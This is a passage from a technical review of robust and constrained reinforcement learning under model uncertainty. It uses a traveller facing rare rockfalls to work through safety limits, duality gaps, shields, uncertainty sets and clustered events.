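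The argument for averaging is strongest when losses are recoverable and the designer faces many unrelated risks, so that good and bad estimates balance out. It is weaker for a single irreversible risk. The 82 percent chance of survival combines a 90 percent chance in one case with a 5 percent chance in the other. Sending a thousand vehicles down the same road doesn't spread this risk, because they all face the same q. If q is 0.03, about 950 of them will be lost.

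Bayesian robust methods allow intermediate choices. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over possible environments, update it with data, and apply one risk measure to chance events and another to the uncertainty about the environment. They consider pure worst-case planning too conservative in many cases. If the second measure is CVaR at level α, the traveller averages over the worst fraction α of the belief:

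| α | Probability the traveller plans with | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0.0039 | Middle |
| 0.5 | 0.0068 | Middle |
| 0.2 | 0.0155 | Middle |
| 0.1 (worst case) | 0.03 | Long |

The switch to the long road comes at an α of about 0.15. As clean trips accumulate, the weight on 0.03 shrinks and the same α produces less caution, whereas a fixed set stays as pessimistic as at the start. But Han and colleagues' formula reapplies the second measure at every step, so with a plain average and an unchanged belief it would give the 68 percent forecast for 100 exposures instead of the correct 82 percent.

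## Does a safety limit still hold when the model is wrong?

The methods so far weigh harm and reward on a single scale, so a large enough reward can justify a dangerous policy. A designer can instead set a separate limit on harm. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a harm c as well as a reward r, and the agent solves

maximise E[ Σ r ] subject to E[ Σ c ] ≤ d

where d is the limit. If c is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the limit applies to the expected number of events.

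The agent calculates both expectations from its model. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) warn in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* that a policy may therefore meet the limit in a simulator but violate it in reality.

### Why the best policy has no room for error

Suppose the traveller must keep to 0.0005 events per trip and assumes that q is 0.001. The short road has 0.001 events per trip, which is too many, and the middle road has 0.0001, which is fewer than the limit permits. The traveller can mix the two by choosing a road at random before each trip. If x is the share of trips on the short road, the limit requires

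0.001x + 0.0001(1 − x) ≤ 0.0005

so x can be at most 0.44. The short road costs 11 on average and the middle road 12.1, so the best policy takes the short road as often as the limit permits, 44 percent of the time. The average cost is 11.61.

This policy uses up the whole limit, as the best policy does in most constrained problems. If the policy with the highest reward breaks the limit, mixing a little of it into any policy below the limit raises the reward while still meeting the limit. The best allowed policy is therefore exactly at the limit, and it breaks the limit if the model underestimates its risk at all.

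A traveller who assumes q is 0.001 will exceed the safety limit if q is any higher. If q is really 0.0011, the traveller has 0.00055 events per trip, which is 10 percent over the limit. If q is three times the assumed value, the rate is three times the limit. Without a limit, the traveller who assumed 0.001 had no regret until q passed 0.0022.

Measuring regret does not reveal the violation either. At q = 0.0011, the traveller's mix costs 11.66 per trip, while the matched policy, which obeys the limit, costs 11.71. The traveller with the wrong model therefore appears to do slightly better. A tester has to report violations separately, and small ones are hard to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 0.00055 from 0.0005 takes more than 800,000 trips.

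The traveller can add a margin by planning for any q up to 0.003. The short road's share then falls to 7 percent, and if q is actually 0.001, the average cost is 12.02 instead of 11.61. Never taking the short road raises the average cost by only another 0.08 and keeps the traveller within the limit until q reaches 0.005. Giving up the last few risky trips adds a lot of protection at little extra cost here because the two roads cost nearly the same.

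### A limit for every model in the set

Robust constrained methods build the margin into the problem. For an uncertainty set U, the agent solves

maximise min over U of E[ Σ r ] subject to max over U of E[ Σ c ] ≤ d

The model that is worst for reward can differ from the one that is worst for harm. In the traveller's case, both are worst at q = 0.003, where the middle road costs 12.3 and the short road 13. The robust policy therefore always takes the middle road, and the limit no longer affects the choice. The 7 percent mix is the best policy only if the traveller applies the limit with q at the upper end of its range but calculates the costs with the best estimate of q.

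The usual way to solve a constrained problem is a dual method, which replaces the limit with a penalty of λ for each unit of harm. The method raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while harm is below the limit. For the traveller with a known q of 0.001, a penalty of about 1,222 per event makes the short and middle roads equally good, so the 44 percent mix is among the best policies at that penalty. With a single model, strong duality holds under mild conditions, meaning that the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the original.

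*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this property can fail when there is a set of models. Its counterexample amounts to a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing during a one-step inspection. The agent can request an inspection at any running step, and the request succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The safety requirement is a minimum discounted total of inspections, with γ = 0.5.

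If the success probability were known, running and inspection would always add up to the same total, so the trade-off between them would be a straight line. In the robust problem, the worst case for earnings is that requests succeed often, while the worst case for safety is that they succeed rarely, so the trade-off curve dips below that straight line in the middle.

| Policy | Worst-case earnings | Worst-case inspections |
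|---|---|---|
| Never request | 2.00 | 0 |
| Request 47 percent of the time | 1.70 | 0.11 |
| Always request | 1.45 | 0.22 |

Suppose the requirement is 0.11. Among policies that look only at the current state, the one in the middle row is best. But the average of the two extremes has the same number of inspections and higher earnings, at 1.73, so at any penalty at least one extreme scores higher than the middle policy. A program that fully optimises the policy for each penalty will therefore jump between never requesting inspections, which is unsafe, and always requesting them, which sacrifices earnings unnecessarily.

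Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 between the original and penalised problems, but they use a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet because the maximum is 2/9. At the attainable requirement of 0.11, their formulas give a gap of 0.027. The counterexample is still valid, but the gap is small. Ma and colleagues also note that a gap doesn't prove that every dual algorithm will fail.

### Remembering how much harm is left

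The agent in the inspection example could achieve 1.73 by tossing a coin once at the start, remembering the result, and then either always or never requesting inspections. In ordinary constrained problems, and in robust problems that have no limit and use the usual sets of models, an agent loses nothing by basing its actions only on the current state. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that this can make the agent do worse when a problem has both a limit and a set of models.

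In their example, the agent passes through one of two states at random. One gives a point of reward and the other a point of safety. Both lead to a last state, where the agent chooses which kind of point to take. The expected safety total must be at least 1. An agent that remembers its path takes whichever point it is missing, so it always ends with one of each.

An agent without memory has to pick the safety point with a fixed probability. If the chance of passing through either state can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, the agent must pick the safety point with probability at least 0.55 to meet the requirement in the worst case. The worst-case reward is then 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 instead of 1. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that the agent can avoid this loss without its whole history if one number is added to the state, the amount of the safety requirement that remains.

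### What the 2025 algorithms guarantee

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, doesn't use a penalty. In each round it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and worst-case safety. If the policy breaks a limit by more than a tolerance, the next update improves safety. If the policy is safe but its reward is too far below that of the best safe policy so far, the update improves reward. When both are acceptable, the algorithm records the policy and raises the target.

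RRPO's final policy can exceed the limit by up to the tolerance. Part of the tolerance shrinks with training, but another part grows with the width of the uncertainty set and remains however long training runs. For q between 0.001 and 0.003, that width is 0.002, four times the traveller's limit, so the guarantee could be meaningless for a rare event, depending on its constants. The first version of the proof left out the part that depends on width, and Ma and colleagues added it after public comments pointed out the mistake. They accept that an ordinary constrained method should have a similar bound, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the robust algorithm is safer. The theorem also compares RRPO only with policies that have no memory.

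Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, RCVI, works backwards from the last step and chooses the best action for every combination of state and remaining requirement. With high probability, both its loss of reward and its violation of the limit are at most ε, even under the worst model in the set. A designer can allow for the violation by setting the limit slightly lower than necessary.

For total-variation and χ² sets, the number of simulator samples sufficient to guarantee this result grows with 1/ε². If the traveller wants to exceed 0.0005 by no more than a tenth, ε is 0.00005 and 1/ε² is 400 million, before multiplying by factors for the number of states, actions and steps. For sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bound also grows with the inverse square of the smallest positive transition probability, so it can be up to 100 times larger for an event ten times rarer. Fewer samples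 may be enough in practice, but we can learn little from the general guarantees about limits on very rare harm.

### Tests of robust limits

Ma and colleagues trained agents on a grid where moves never slipped, then tested them on one where any move could slip. The expected harm from hitting obstacles or leaving the grid had to stay below 0.2. Their robust method, RRPO, learned a longer, safer path. CRPO, the non-robust method it builds on, learned the shortest path, which can break the limit when moves slip.

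The Mountain Car experiment, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, penalised speeds above 0.06 and raised gravity from 0.0025 in training to 0.003 in the test. The car reached the goal at the training gravity with both methods. Under the stronger gravity, it broke the speed limit much less with RRPO than with the other method.

Like the κ test, these two tests compare a method that accounts for model errors with one that doesn't. The test on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, is more demanding because all the methods are robust. A robust method without an energy limit scored highest but used more energy than the limit allowed. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, RRPO scored higher than a dual method.

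Ganguly and Ghosh compared RCVI with a robust version of CRPO and another robust method. On a river with six islands, where harm increases downstream, all three reached the same worst-case reward. RCVI needed fewer iterations, and its policies always stayed within the limit. On randomly generated environments, RCVI mostly stayed within the limit, while the others did not. This result is weaker than the theorem suggests, but the experiments didn't use the simulator access that the theorem requires.

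In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of errors. They added their method to three existing safe-learning algorithms and disturbed the agents' observations, actions and dynamics on eight control tasks. For example, one disturbance pushed the agent's actions off course for 80 steps and then faded. The method learns how much weight to give combinations of disturbances, so two at once can count for more than the sum of their separate effects. Wan and colleagues report significant improvements in both safety and performance. They prove that their problem is equivalent to a robust constrained one under certain conditions. However, they solve it with a penalty, so the gap that Ma and colleagues found could arise there too.

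### Limits on averages and limits on every step

A limit on expected harm permits some disasters even when the model is right. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that such a limit averages the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep a safe distance all the time, because it can keep a safe distance on average and still collide.

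An alternative approach uses two controllers. The regular one minimises a cost function, and the emergency one is trained to keep the system inside a set of safe states whatever the regular one does. The emergency controller learns to maximise Λ, where the chance of still being safe after n steps scales like Λⁿ. If some emergency action can always prevent an unsafe move, Λ reaches 1 and the final policy never leaves the safe set.

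Lin and colleagues state that this guarantee covers only the policy that learning approaches in the limit, without exploration. It doesn't cover training or a policy trained for a finite time. It also can't apply to a rockfall that may strike anywhere, because with a probability of 0.001 per step, Λ is 0.999 at best.

### Shields and violation budgets

A shield blocks actions that are too risky, both during and after training. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) designed a shield for uncertain transition probabilities. It limits the probability that the agent ever breaks a safety rule, such as "never enter a red square".

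The shield first needs an upper bound on the risk in each state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are the worst in the set. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the limit. At each step it proposes a mix of actions and a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if each new budget is at least the risk bound for its state and the average of the new budgets, under the worst probabilities, is no higher than the current budget. A violation counts as a budget of 1.

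For a single trip with a budget of 0.0005 and q up to 0.003, this gives the earlier answer that the shield blocks a traveller who always takes the short road but accepts one who takes it 7 percent of the time. On a longer journey, the agent carries its unused budget forward. If it has a budget of 0.001 and crosses a stretch with a risk of at most 0.0004, it has about 0.0006 left. If fog and clear weather are then equally likely, it can reserve 0.0012 for fog and nothing for clear weather, provided a risk-free route exists in clear weather.

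Every policy the shield accepts respects the safety limit in every model in the set. Under further conditions, the shield also accepts a policy that earns almost as much reward as any safe policy could. The guarantee holds in the real environment only if the set contains the true model, so the designer needs enough data to build such a set.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each action in each state many times and calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability. All the intervals must be right at once, so putting a low upper bound on the probability of a rare event requires many samples. In a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95 percent, it takes about 21,000 samples without an event to bring the upper bound for one transition down to 0.0005. Their experiments used at most 20,000 samples per action in each state.

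Sampling alone can't prove that an event is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions can happen or assume a minimum probability for those that can. If the assumed minimum is 0.01, about 1,050 samples in the same model that all lead to the same next state are enough to rule out any other. But a rockfall with a true probability of 0.001 has a 35 percent chance of not appearing in those samples, in which case the shield would treat it as impossible. The shield therefore still depends on the designer's assumption about rare events, and setting the minimum probability too high removes the protection.

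Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with coloured bombs, and Pacman. One shield used the true probabilities, and another used the sample averages as if they were true. The other two were robust shields, one using known possible transitions and the other using an assumed minimum probability.

With small and moderate samples, the shield based on averages often failed to meet the safety limit, although its rewards were often high. Both robust shields met the limit wherever the researchers could construct them. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could satisfy the limit. Elsewhere, the robust agents earned less with small samples, but their rewards approached those of the agent with the true model as the samples grew.

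Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. Fifteen episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18 percent, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shield than these tests are. The tests are better evidence against the shield based on averages, because even one violation shows that it can fail.

### When a pessimistic model keeps the agent safe

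The earlier argument for a lower bound on the true value also applies to harm. A policy planned with a wrong model still stays within its limit if the model doesn't understate the danger in any state the policy reaches. For example, a traveller who plans for q = 0.003 when the true value of q is 0.001 has 0.00017 events per trip, a third of the limit.

Overstating the danger on one road doesn't make up for understating it on another. Suppose the traveller who plans for a rate of 0.003 on the short road faces a true rate of only 0.001 there, but the middle road's true rate is 0.0006 instead of the assumed 0.0003. The traveller takes the middle road 93 percent of the time, so the average is 0.00063 events per trip, 26 percent over the limit.

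*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) takes pessimism further by ignoring probabilities. Its model lists the states that could follow each action, and the agent may take an action only if it can stay safe whichever of those states occurs. If the list always includes the true next state, the agent never breaks a constraint, even while it explores. An error in an event's assumed probability makes no difference as long as the list includes the event. But if a rockfall could happen on every road, the agent would have no permissible action.

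The agent starts in a small safe zone, collects data there and uses it to shorten the lists for nearby states, which enlarges the zone. This requires an upper limit on how sharply the outcome can change when the state or action changes slightly. Yang and colleagues tested different values of this limit on a simple deterministic system with a position and a speed, where the true value is 1.73.

| Assumed limit on change | Share of the largest possible safe zone that the agent found |
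|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100 percent |
| 1.90 | 100 percent |
| 2.00 | 1.08 percent |
| 2.50 | 0.84 percent |

Yang and colleagues report no violations in their experiments. A 10 percent overestimate only slowed the agent down, from 8 rounds of exploration to 10, but a 16 percent overestimate confined it to about 1 percent of the zone. When the agent started with exact knowledge of only a very small region around its starting point, it explored less than half a percent of the zone, but with a slightly larger region it explored all of it. Yang and colleagues didn't test values below 1.73, which would be dangerous errors because the agent could then remove the true next state from its list and treat an unsafe action as safe.

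## Which model errors does extra caution leave uncovered?

Raising the assumed probability p makes an agent more careful about the event its update rule describes. This extra caution helps little if the real danger is a different event, if the rule multiplies a probability of zero, or if events arrive in clusters.

### Harm that none of the agent's actions can cause

The κ-operator deducts p times the gap in value between the agent's best and worst actions. At state B, inland from the cliff, that gap is only 2, so the operator can't deduct more than 2 even at p = 1. But a rockfall with probability 0.01 and a loss of 1,000 should lower the value of B by 10.

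A designer can add controllers to the general model of Klima and colleagues, such as a jammed steering column, but they still choose among the agent's own actions. A rockfall needs its own term, with a probability h and a value W that the designer enters by hand for the state of having been hit:

V(s) = (1 − p − h) max_a Q(s, a) + p min_a Q(s, a) + hW

The convergence argument still holds after this change, because adding the same constant to two value tables doesn't change the difference between them. But the designer can make the change only if they have already thought of the rockfall.

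Extra caution covers some sensor faults but not others. A false reading makes the agent choose an action suited to some other state, but that action is still one of its own and can't be worse than the worst of them. The lower bound on the true value therefore covers misreadings if their probability at each step, given everything that has happened so far, is at most p. A sensor that sticks breaks this condition, because one wrong reading makes the next almost certain. Under the κ rule with p = 0.1, ten takeovers in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, but a stuck sensor may easily mislead the agent for ten moves. Klima and colleagues didn't test their rule on sensor faults. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, the 2024 method for falsified observations, addresses them directly.

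### Events with an assumed probability of zero

Whether an uncertainty set includes an event that the model rules out depends on how the set measures distance. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the two most common definitions, where P₀ is the assumed distribution over next states and P the altered one:

total variation = ½ Σ |P − P₀|

Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ P ln(P / P₀)

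Suppose a designer wants the set to allow an event's probability to rise from 0.001 to 0.01. This requires a total-variation radius of 0.009 or a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999), which is about 0.014. The table shows how far sets with these radii let other probabilities rise, alongside a rule that lets every probability rise up to tenfold (conditional value at risk with α = 0.1).

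| Assumed probability | Total variation, 0.009 | Kullback–Leibler, 0.014 | Tenfold scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0091 | 0.0048 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.009 | 0.0021 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so an event with an assumed probability of one in a million can become 2,100 times as likely. At exactly zero the ratio is infinite, and no radius is large enough. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) gives the worst-case value over a Kullback–Leibler set of radius ρ as

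max over η of { −η ln E₀[ exp(−V(s′)/η) ] − ηρ }

The average E₀ is taken over the assumed distribution, so a next state with zero assumed probability contributes nothing, however bad it is. Chen and colleagues' corresponding formula for total variation includes the lowest value of any state, even one with zero assumed probability. Suppose an action is certain to lead to a state worth 100 under the assumed distribution, and the worst state anywhere is worth 0. Before reward and discounting, the action's worst-case value is 99.1 with a total-variation set of size 0.009, but 100 with a Kullback–Leibler set of any size.

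A designer who uses a Kullback–Leibler set can therefore gain a lot by assigning a tiny probability to every hazard they can name. One in a million is enough to raise the worst-case probability to 0.0021. Under tenfold scaling, assigning the same probability has almost no effect.

Wasserstein sets can also include events that have zero probability under the model, as *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The simplest Wasserstein distance is the probability moved times how far it moves, so it accounts for the geometry of the state space, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) notes. Suppose the radius is 0.01, distance is measured in squares, and an agent has no chance of falling off a cliff under the model. Its worst-case chance of falling is then 0.01 one square from the edge and 0.001 ten squares away, so moving inland reduces the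 danger, as it should. For a rockfall, no map gives the distance between an intact vehicle and a wrecked one, so the designer has to choose it. Stricter versions of the distance limit how far any probability can move, and can exclude distant states altogether.

An agent may still risk an event that the set includes. If the traveller's model has no rockfalls, a total-variation set of the same size for every road penalises all three roads equally, as contamination does, so the traveller still takes the short road.

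Uncertainty sets that include outcomes the model considers impossible also make learning harder. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) relies on an assumption that Kullback–Leibler and χ² sets satisfy automatically but total-variation sets satisfy only under an extra condition. Without this assumption, an agent that learns by acting may need exponentially many samples, probably because the worst case can depend on states the agent never visits in training.

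*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching for the worst state by assuming a fail state that gives no reward and has no exit. The planner starts from the agent's current state, samples possible next states for each action, and repeats this to a fixed depth. In the worst case over a total-variation set of size ρ, failure replaces the best fraction ρ of the outcomes. With 100 samples and ρ = 0.1, the planner counts the ten best outcomes as zero, so it accounts for failure without having to sample one.

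Shazman and colleagues report that, on two benchmark problems with wrong dynamics, their planner had substantially fewer catastrophic failures and higher returns with the set than without it. Their guarantee is less useful for rare events, because the number of samples it requires grows at least as fast as 1/ρ², which is a million at ρ = 0.001. The ordinary planner has a guarantee at ρ = 0, so this growth probably comes from the proof rather than the problem.

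### One event after another

An agent can know the average rate of events exactly and still be badly wrong about how often they occur on consecutive steps. Suppose events occur on 1 percent of steps. If they are independent, the probability that two consecutive steps both have an event is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If each event gives the next step a 50 percent chance of another, that probability is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or fifty times as high.

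| | Independent events | Clustered events |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Events on two given neighbouring steps | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 100-step trips with at least one event | 63 percent | 40 percent |
| 100-step trips with two events in a row | 1 percent | 22 percent |

Clustering helps an agent that a single event would destroy, because the same number of events falls on fewer trips, but it hurts an agent that can survive one event and not two. An agent that walks one row back from the edge on the cliff grid is in the second group. Its chance of falling as it crosses the ten squares above the cliff is about 0.1 percent with independent takeovers and about 2.7 percent with clustered ones.

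Raising p would restore the lower bound only if p reached 0.5, the highest chance of a takeover at any step. The agent would then make every move as if it were in the middle of an attack.

A less demanding remedy is to give the agent memory. The designer records in the state whether an event has just happened, and sets the probability of an event to 0.5 if one has and about 0.005 otherwise. Klima and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, letting the chance of losing control depend on variables other than the state, but they ran no experiments on it. This remedy doubles the number of states and requires the agent to detect when an event has occurred. A driver notices a rockfall, but an agent may not know that someone else has overridden its commands.

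Designers can check for clustering with fairly little data. A log of 10,000 steps with 100 events should contain about one pair of events on consecutive steps if events are independent, and about 50 such pairs under the clustered model.

### Danger that differs from place to place

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 0.05 at the cliff edge and 0.002 elsewhere, and a tenth of the states are at the edge. The average over all states is then 0.0068. State A is at the edge. An agent that uses the average everywhere values A at 10 − 0.68 = 9.32 and state B at about 7, so it goes to A. With the true local probabilities, A is worth 5 and B is still worth about 7. The agent therefore loses about 2 by choosing A, even though its average is correct.

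Using 0.05 everywhere would correct this choice, but the agent would then take needless precautions in nine out of ten states. The remedy is a separate probability for each state, which the general κ model allows but Klima and colleagues didn't test. Setting these probabilities requires more information, because a record without incidents in one state is weak evidence about another unless the designer knows how their dangers are related.

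### What changes when dangers are linked

Most robust methods use rectangular sets, in which the worst case in each state is chosen independently of the others. This lets the agent work backwards one state at a time, but the overall worst case can combine dangers that never occur together.

Suppose a ridge route crosses two exposed stretches. In a west wind, the probability of rockfall is 0.01 on the first stretch and 0.001 on the second, and an east wind reverses these. If travel counts as a loss of 10 and each rockfall as a loss of 1,000, the route's expected loss is 21 in either wind. A rectangular uncertainty set lets the two probabilities vary independently, so its worst case has a probability of 0.01 on both stretches and an expected loss of 30. A robust traveller would therefore choose a sheltered detour with a loss of 25, which is 4 more per trip than the ridge route's expected loss.

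A coupled set keeps the link between the stretches, but this doesn't always make the worst case less pessimistic. If rain makes both stretches dangerous together, the true worst case is also 30, so the rectangular set gives the right answer. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this for models in which the transition probabilities in every state are fixed blends of a few shared factors, each uncertain independently of the others. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the coupled set and its rectangular enlargement give the same worst-case values, because the same version of each factor is worst for every state.

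Other coupled sets are hard to use. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that shared parameters naturally produce such sets and that the usual one-step equation for the value typically fails for them. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards depend on the next state, even evaluating a given policy under shared factors can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

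Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proposed a form of coupling that is easy to solve. Nature may depart from the normal model at most D times during a task. The agent sees each departure after it happens and keeps count of the number d that remain. With t for the step, the value is

v_t(s, d) = max over a of min{ q_t(s, d, a) under the normal model, worst q_t(s, d − 1, a) in the set }

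Once d, the number of departures remaining, reaches zero, only the normal model applies. Each state must also record d, so a budget of five departures multiplies the number of states by six.

The test simulated a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but on a rush day 20 arrive at once, and the shop incurs a penalty for unmet demand. Across 100,000 simulated runs for each of three rush probabilities, the method performed about as well as a policy that knew the rush probability, provided it had a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes. Policies that planned for no rushes or for a possible rush every day did worse. The comparison favours the method somewhat, since a designer who can set the budget to the expected number of rushes already knows roughly how often they happen.

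The guarantee for choosing D assumes that departures are independent, as the rushes in this test were. For 100 steps with a 1 percent chance of a departure at each, the formula of Mannor and colleagues gives a budget of five at 99 percent confidence. The true chance of exceeding five is about 0.05 percent if the events are independent, but about 3 percent if they are clustered as above. That is more than the 1 percent the guarantee allows, so it fails even though the assumed rate is right.

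The agent must also recognise a departure from the normal model when it happens. Mannor and colleagues describe two ways it can do so. It may receive an outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or it may see an outcome that would be almost impossible under the normal model. If the affected states are fixed in advance and the agent can't observe them, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, but it is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

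Coupling also makes past experience useful. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the next state is one of two, with a fixed but unknown probability that is the same everywhere. The agent bets on whether it will stay or move. A wrong bet scores −1, a correct bet on moving scores 1, and a correct bet on staying scores 0. With γ = 0.99, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of −33.3. A policy that remembers the state reached after the first step, and bets on that state from the third step on, guarantees −25.2.

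### Rates that change after deployment

Rectangular sets have an advantage when the environment drifts. Grand-Clément shows that, for the usual rectangular sets, a policy that is best against fixed transition probabilities is also best if those probabilities change at every step, as long as they stay inside the set. A designer who expects a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 therefore doesn't need extra margin for changes within that range. But the agent gains nothing from its history, so it plans the same way after 10,000 trips without a catastrophe as it did on the first trip.

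A guarantee based on a coupled set can also fail under the same drift. Grand-Clément's example has two states and gives a reward of 1 for each step the system stays in its current state. The probabilities for the next state are the same from both states, and the set allows them to take any values. If they stay fixed over time, the worst-case discounted total with γ = 0.99 is about 50 out of a possible 100. The total falls to zero if they alternate so that the system always moves, even though the probabilities at each step belong to the set.

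The alternative is to re-estimate the catastrophe rate, p, while the agent operates. Klima and colleagues mention this possibility, but their experiments and convergence proofs don't cover a p that changes as data come in.

Re-estimation is also slow when events are rare. Suppose the rate on the short road rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and the traveller initially considers the two rates equally likely. Each trip then raises the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the new rate by an average of 0.014, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires an increase of about 3.0, which takes at least 213 trips on average. It also takes at least two rockfalls, because each one multiplies the odds by only ten. If the first rockfall destroys the vehicle, the vehicle's own record can't provide that evidence in time.

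Clustering can also distort the estimate. If the traveller treats two rockfalls in one storm as independent, they multiply the odds of a higher rate by 100. But if a second rockfall follows half of all first ones anyway, it is only weak evidence that the average has changed. An agent that re-estimates its rate therefore needs a model of how events follow one another, or it will raise p after every storm.
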